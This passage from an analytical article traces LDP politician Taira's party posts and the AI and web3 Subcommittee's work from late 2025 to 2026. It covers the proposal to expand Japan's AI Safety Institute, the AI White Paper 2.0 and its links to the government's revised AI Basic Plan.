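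There is a stronger case that the bill would have passed in much the same form without Taira. Kishida had promised a flexible law before Taira took office, and the study group was already at work. Officials under a different minister drafted the bill and had settled its structure within two months of Taira's appointment. He could have influenced them in October or November, but no source describes him doing so. Kiuchi then dealt with the committee, and enough of the opposition supported the bill for it to pass comfortably.

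Taira's support probably made the passage of the AI Promotion Act a little smoother. His influence was clearer on the government's own use of AI, because he headed the agency that wrote the guidelines and tested the tools. Even there, another digital minister would have inherited much of the same programme, and Taira's contribution is hard to separate from his officials' work.

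## Taira's return to the party's AI work from October 2025

Taira left the cabinet on 21 October 2025, when Sanae Takaichi succeeded Ishiba as prime minister. He then took three posts in the party: chair of the AI and web3 Subcommittee, deputy head of the Digital Society Promotion Headquarters (which houses the subcommittee), and head of the National Cybersecurity Strategy Headquarters. The source for these posts is an undated notice from the crypto exchange bitbank, which describes them as appointments under the Takaichi cabinet. No source found so far gives the exact date of the appointments.

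Bitbank gives the second title in Japanese as *honbuchō daikō* (本部長代行), literally "acting head", while an undated English speaker biography gives it as "Deputy Director". In the LDP, a *daikō* normally serves alongside a sitting head and ranks above the other deputies. "Deputy head" is therefore a safer translation than "acting head", which suggests that the top post was vacant. No party document with the title was found, so bitbank is the only source for the Japanese wording.

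The cybersecurity post matches one of Taira's cabinet portfolios. It also gave him a position outside the digital headquarters, because the cybersecurity body is directly under the Policy Research Council, according to the cover of its May 2026 proposal. The English biography also lists a fourth post, deputy chair of the party's 2026 task force on AI and blockchain finance, so Taira was still chairing the subcommittee at some point that year.

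### The subcommittee and the old project team

The subcommittee took over the AI Project Team's work, although no announcement of a merger has turned up. The subcommittee's main publication, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), calls the 2023 white paper "our first AI White Paper" and names the project team only when citing the 2024 edition. Okada, Tonomura and Ikegai, outside experts who had helped draft the February 2024 outline, stayed on in the subcommittee's seven-member working group. Another member, Hisashi Asanuma, was a former vice-minister at the Digital Agency.

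The subcommittee also wrote that the visions in "three editions" of its white papers had become policy. Only the 2023 and 2024 editions are known from before 2026. A third edition from 2025 would mean that the party's AI group kept working under someone else while Taira was minister. But the subcommittee may have counted its new paper as the third.

The party's AI meetings resumed quickly, if they had stopped at all. On 23 October 2025, two days after Taira left the cabinet, the Cabinet Office presented the outline of the government's first AI Basic Plan to the party. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, spoke on 29 October. The list of meetings includes both the subcommittee's meetings and the whole Headquarters' AI meetings, so it doesn't show when the subcommittee began.

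The subcommittee also dealt with blockchain policy. A meeting on 18 November covered stablecoins and an urgent proposal on crypto taxation, subjects close to those of Shiozaki's web3 Working Group. It is unclear whether his group continued separately. The white paper's annexes list speakers and outside experts but no party officers, and no other source names any subcommittee officer besides Taira.

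### The proposal to strengthen AISI

The subcommittee's first known proposal concerned AISI, which had about 30 staff. AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, and the Cabinet Office briefed the party on 26 November. In the LDP's emergency proposal of 19 December, the subcommittee and the Headquarters set the goals of having developers around the world commission AISI to test frontier models before release, and of making the institute better at evaluating AI's use in cyberattacks and in defence against them. AISI would at first rely on other public institutes and private organisations for much of the testing, and build its own technical capacity over time.

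The party made five demands:

1. The government should take Britain's AI institute as its benchmark and expand AISI from 30 to 60 staff, starting with money from the 2025 supplementary budget.
2. Every ministry should second staff to AISI, and those involved in digital policy should send several people each.
3. AISI should be free to hire experts from Japan and abroad at salaries above civil service levels.
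4. The Cabinet Office should share responsibility for AISI, and should give it stable operating grants together with the economy ministry.
5. The government should consider hosting an international AI summit in Japan soon.

Pay and funding probably matter most here. Secondments can fill posts quickly, but testing a frontier model takes specialists the developers also want to hire, and annual budget fights make it hard to offer them secure jobs.

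The government responded to this proposal in a Cabinet Office paper titled *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）* (roughly, "response in light of the proposals of the LDP's AI and web3 Subcommittee and others"). In it, officials quoted the party's demands beside an instruction from Takaichi. She wanted AISI to aim for 200 staff, on a par with Britain, and told two ministers to gather people from every ministry, from industry and from universities.

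This is the clearest documented link between Taira's subcommittee and government policy, but it doesn't show that the proposal caused Takaichi's instruction. She probably gave it at the AI Strategic Headquarters on 19 December, the same day as the party's proposal. According to a Digital Agency presentation, she issued seven instructions there that day, but the presentation quotes only the one on AI in government offices. Her staffing target was also more than three times the party's. Officials took part in the party's November meeting on AISI, so each side most likely knew the other's plans.

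### AI White Paper 2.0

The Japanese edition, 自民党's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), is dated 19 May 2026. The party had held 26 meetings since October, with speakers including Matsuo, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and a former head of Japan's armed forces. The subcommittee built the paper around agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. It wanted companies and government to redesign their work around these systems, which it called AI transformation, or "AX", and proposed three shifts in national strategy to achieve this.

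The subcommittee wanted Japan to move from "Sovereign AI" to "AI Sovereignty". It used the first term mainly for the effort to own a general-purpose model made in Japan, which it considered too narrow a goal. AI Sovereignty meant having enough control and bargaining power across chips, computing, data, models and applications to avoid depending on any one country or company. In defence, critical infrastructure and public administration, Japan would secure systems that it could keep running or replace. Elsewhere it would use the best foreign technology. It would also build on strengths that other countries need, such as chipmaking equipment, where it has 28 percent of the world market.

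The subcommittee hoped Japanese products would succeed in "vertical AI", built for a single industry, and "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. People in Japanese factories and hospitals have practical knowledge that foreign developers lack. The subcommittee conceded that general-purpose models might eventually replace the specialised ones, and concluded that Japan had to move fast. Speed alone would not protect a specialised product from a much better general model, but the data and working relationships behind the product might.

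**From "What Can AI Do?" to "What Can Only Humans Do?"** Here the subcommittee asked which decisions people should remain responsible for, even where AI could make them. It expected job losses, unstable wages and wider regional gaps, and called for retraining and stronger safety nets. Its most specific requests were about schools, because Japan ranked 54th of 55 countries in an OECD comparison of AI use in schools. It asked the education ministry to start training 3,000 teachers that summer.

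The subcommittee wanted to shift the debate from "more or less regulation" to "designing trust". It argued that law alone could not make AI safe, and wanted to combine rules with technical controls, such as model evaluations and audits, and with better public understanding of AI.

### The white paper's position on regulation

In 2024 the project team wanted to keep binding law to a minimum. Two years later the subcommittee asked for more regulation. It still supported guidelines, but argued that Japan could no longer wait for a serious accident before starting work on a law. It wanted parliament to review and update binding rules continuously.

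One of the subcommittee's two requests about the AI Promotion Act was that the Cabinet Office examine stronger measures, "including penalties", against companies that in bad faith ignore requests under Article 16, which covers investigations and guidance. The subcommittee feared that in an emergency Japan would get less information than the United States, Europe and China, whose authorities have broad legal powers. The 2024 outline had made nearly the same argument.

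The second request was for the Cabinet Office to keep examining whether operators of AI that is especially important as social infrastructure should have to report on their safety arrangements. Such a requirement would bring back one part of the 2024 outline, without its full set of duties. The subcommittee called that outline "the foundation of the AI Act", although the government left much of it out. Both requests were only for studies, and the party had not committed itself to a reporting duty or a fine.

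Some of the white paper's other requests needed no new law. For example, it asked the Cabinet Office to seek explanations from providers whose AI services often produce content that infringes copyright, and then to use its existing power to give guidance.

### From the white paper to the AI Basic Plan

The Cabinet Office showed the party a draft of the first AI Basic Plan under the Act on 10 December 2025. Members had a chance to comment, but no record of their comments has been found. The cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December. The government revised it only about six months later, and the AI Strategic Headquarters approved the new draft on 10 July 2026 in a meeting that lasted ten minutes, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. Officials and ministers must have settled the text beforehand.

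The Cabinet Office's revised plan, *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), has much in common with the white paper but never mentions the LDP.

| Party proposal | Government action | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Expand AISI | Takaichi sets a target of 200 staff; the revised plan promises more technical staff | The Cabinet Office's response names the subcommittee |
| Host an AI summit | The revised plan promises one "at an early date" | The same response covers the summit |
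| Pursue "AI Sovereignty" | The revised plan adopts an open "AI Sovereignty" | Shared term and reasoning |
| Study penalties and safety reporting under the Act | The revised plan promises a continuous review of the Act, without mentioning either | Similar direction only |
| Create an AX team in the Cabinet Secretariat | The revised plan creates an AI and Digital Reform Promotion Team there | Similar design |

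Some passages in the white paper and the plan are too similar to be a coincidence. Both put AISI at the centre of a system for model evaluation, traceability, guardrails and sharing information in a crisis, and list these in the same order. Both also combine better public advice for people harmed by AI with measures to make businesses set up their own complaint procedures, in nearly the same words. The white paper came out two months before the plan, so the government may well have copied from it. But officials from several ministries briefed the subcommittee while it was preparing the paper, and could have supplied the same language to both. The similarities are good evidence that the party and the ministries worked closely together, but weaker evidence that the party's ideas came first.

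The evidence that the party influenced the reorganisation of government is weaker still. The subcommittee had suggested gradually combining the secretariat of the AI Strategic Headquarters with the Digital Agency. On 7 July the chief cabinet secretary announced that a different body, the council on digital administrative and fiscal reform, would become an AI and digital reform council, with its secretariat at the Digital Agency. He attributed the change to an instruction Takaichi had given in June, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, and did not mention the party.

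The government has since begun work on the Act itself. At the new council's first meeting, on 22 October 2026, the chief cabinet secretary asked the digital minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, to review AI-related laws, including the Act, and to strengthen AISI further, as the Prime Minister's Office recorded. Four days later, a government expert panel discussed plans for working groups that would, among other tasks, consider amending the Act, according to *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The groups could discuss penalties, but the government has not committed to them.

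### Party posts after the September 2026 reshuffle

Takaichi reshuffled her cabinet on 17 September 2026. By October the party had a new AI and Digital Society Promotion Headquarters, apparently the successor to the Digital Society Promotion Headquarters. Takuya Hirai, who had led the old body, heads the new one, making him the most senior politician known to be in charge of the party's AI work. 日本時事新聞, citing a party notice, reported that the new body first met on 13 October and heard from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about cyberattacks that use AI. Members called for closer cooperation between Anthropic, AISI and the government's cybersecurity office.

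It is unclear whether the AI and web3 Subcommittee continued after this change, or whether Taira has a post in the new headquarters. No source from after the reshuffle names him as chair of an AI group or identifies a successor.

Taira kept the cybersecurity post. 日本時事新聞 reported that on 23 October his headquarters gave Takaichi a proposal for a cyber response body led by the prime minister's office. The business magazine Toyo Keizai still used his title in *平将明･自民サイバー本部長に聞く（下）* (2026), an interview published on 7 November. The interview's headline was about the government's ability to work closely with American frontier AI companies in an emergency, so part of his cybersecurity work still concerns AI.
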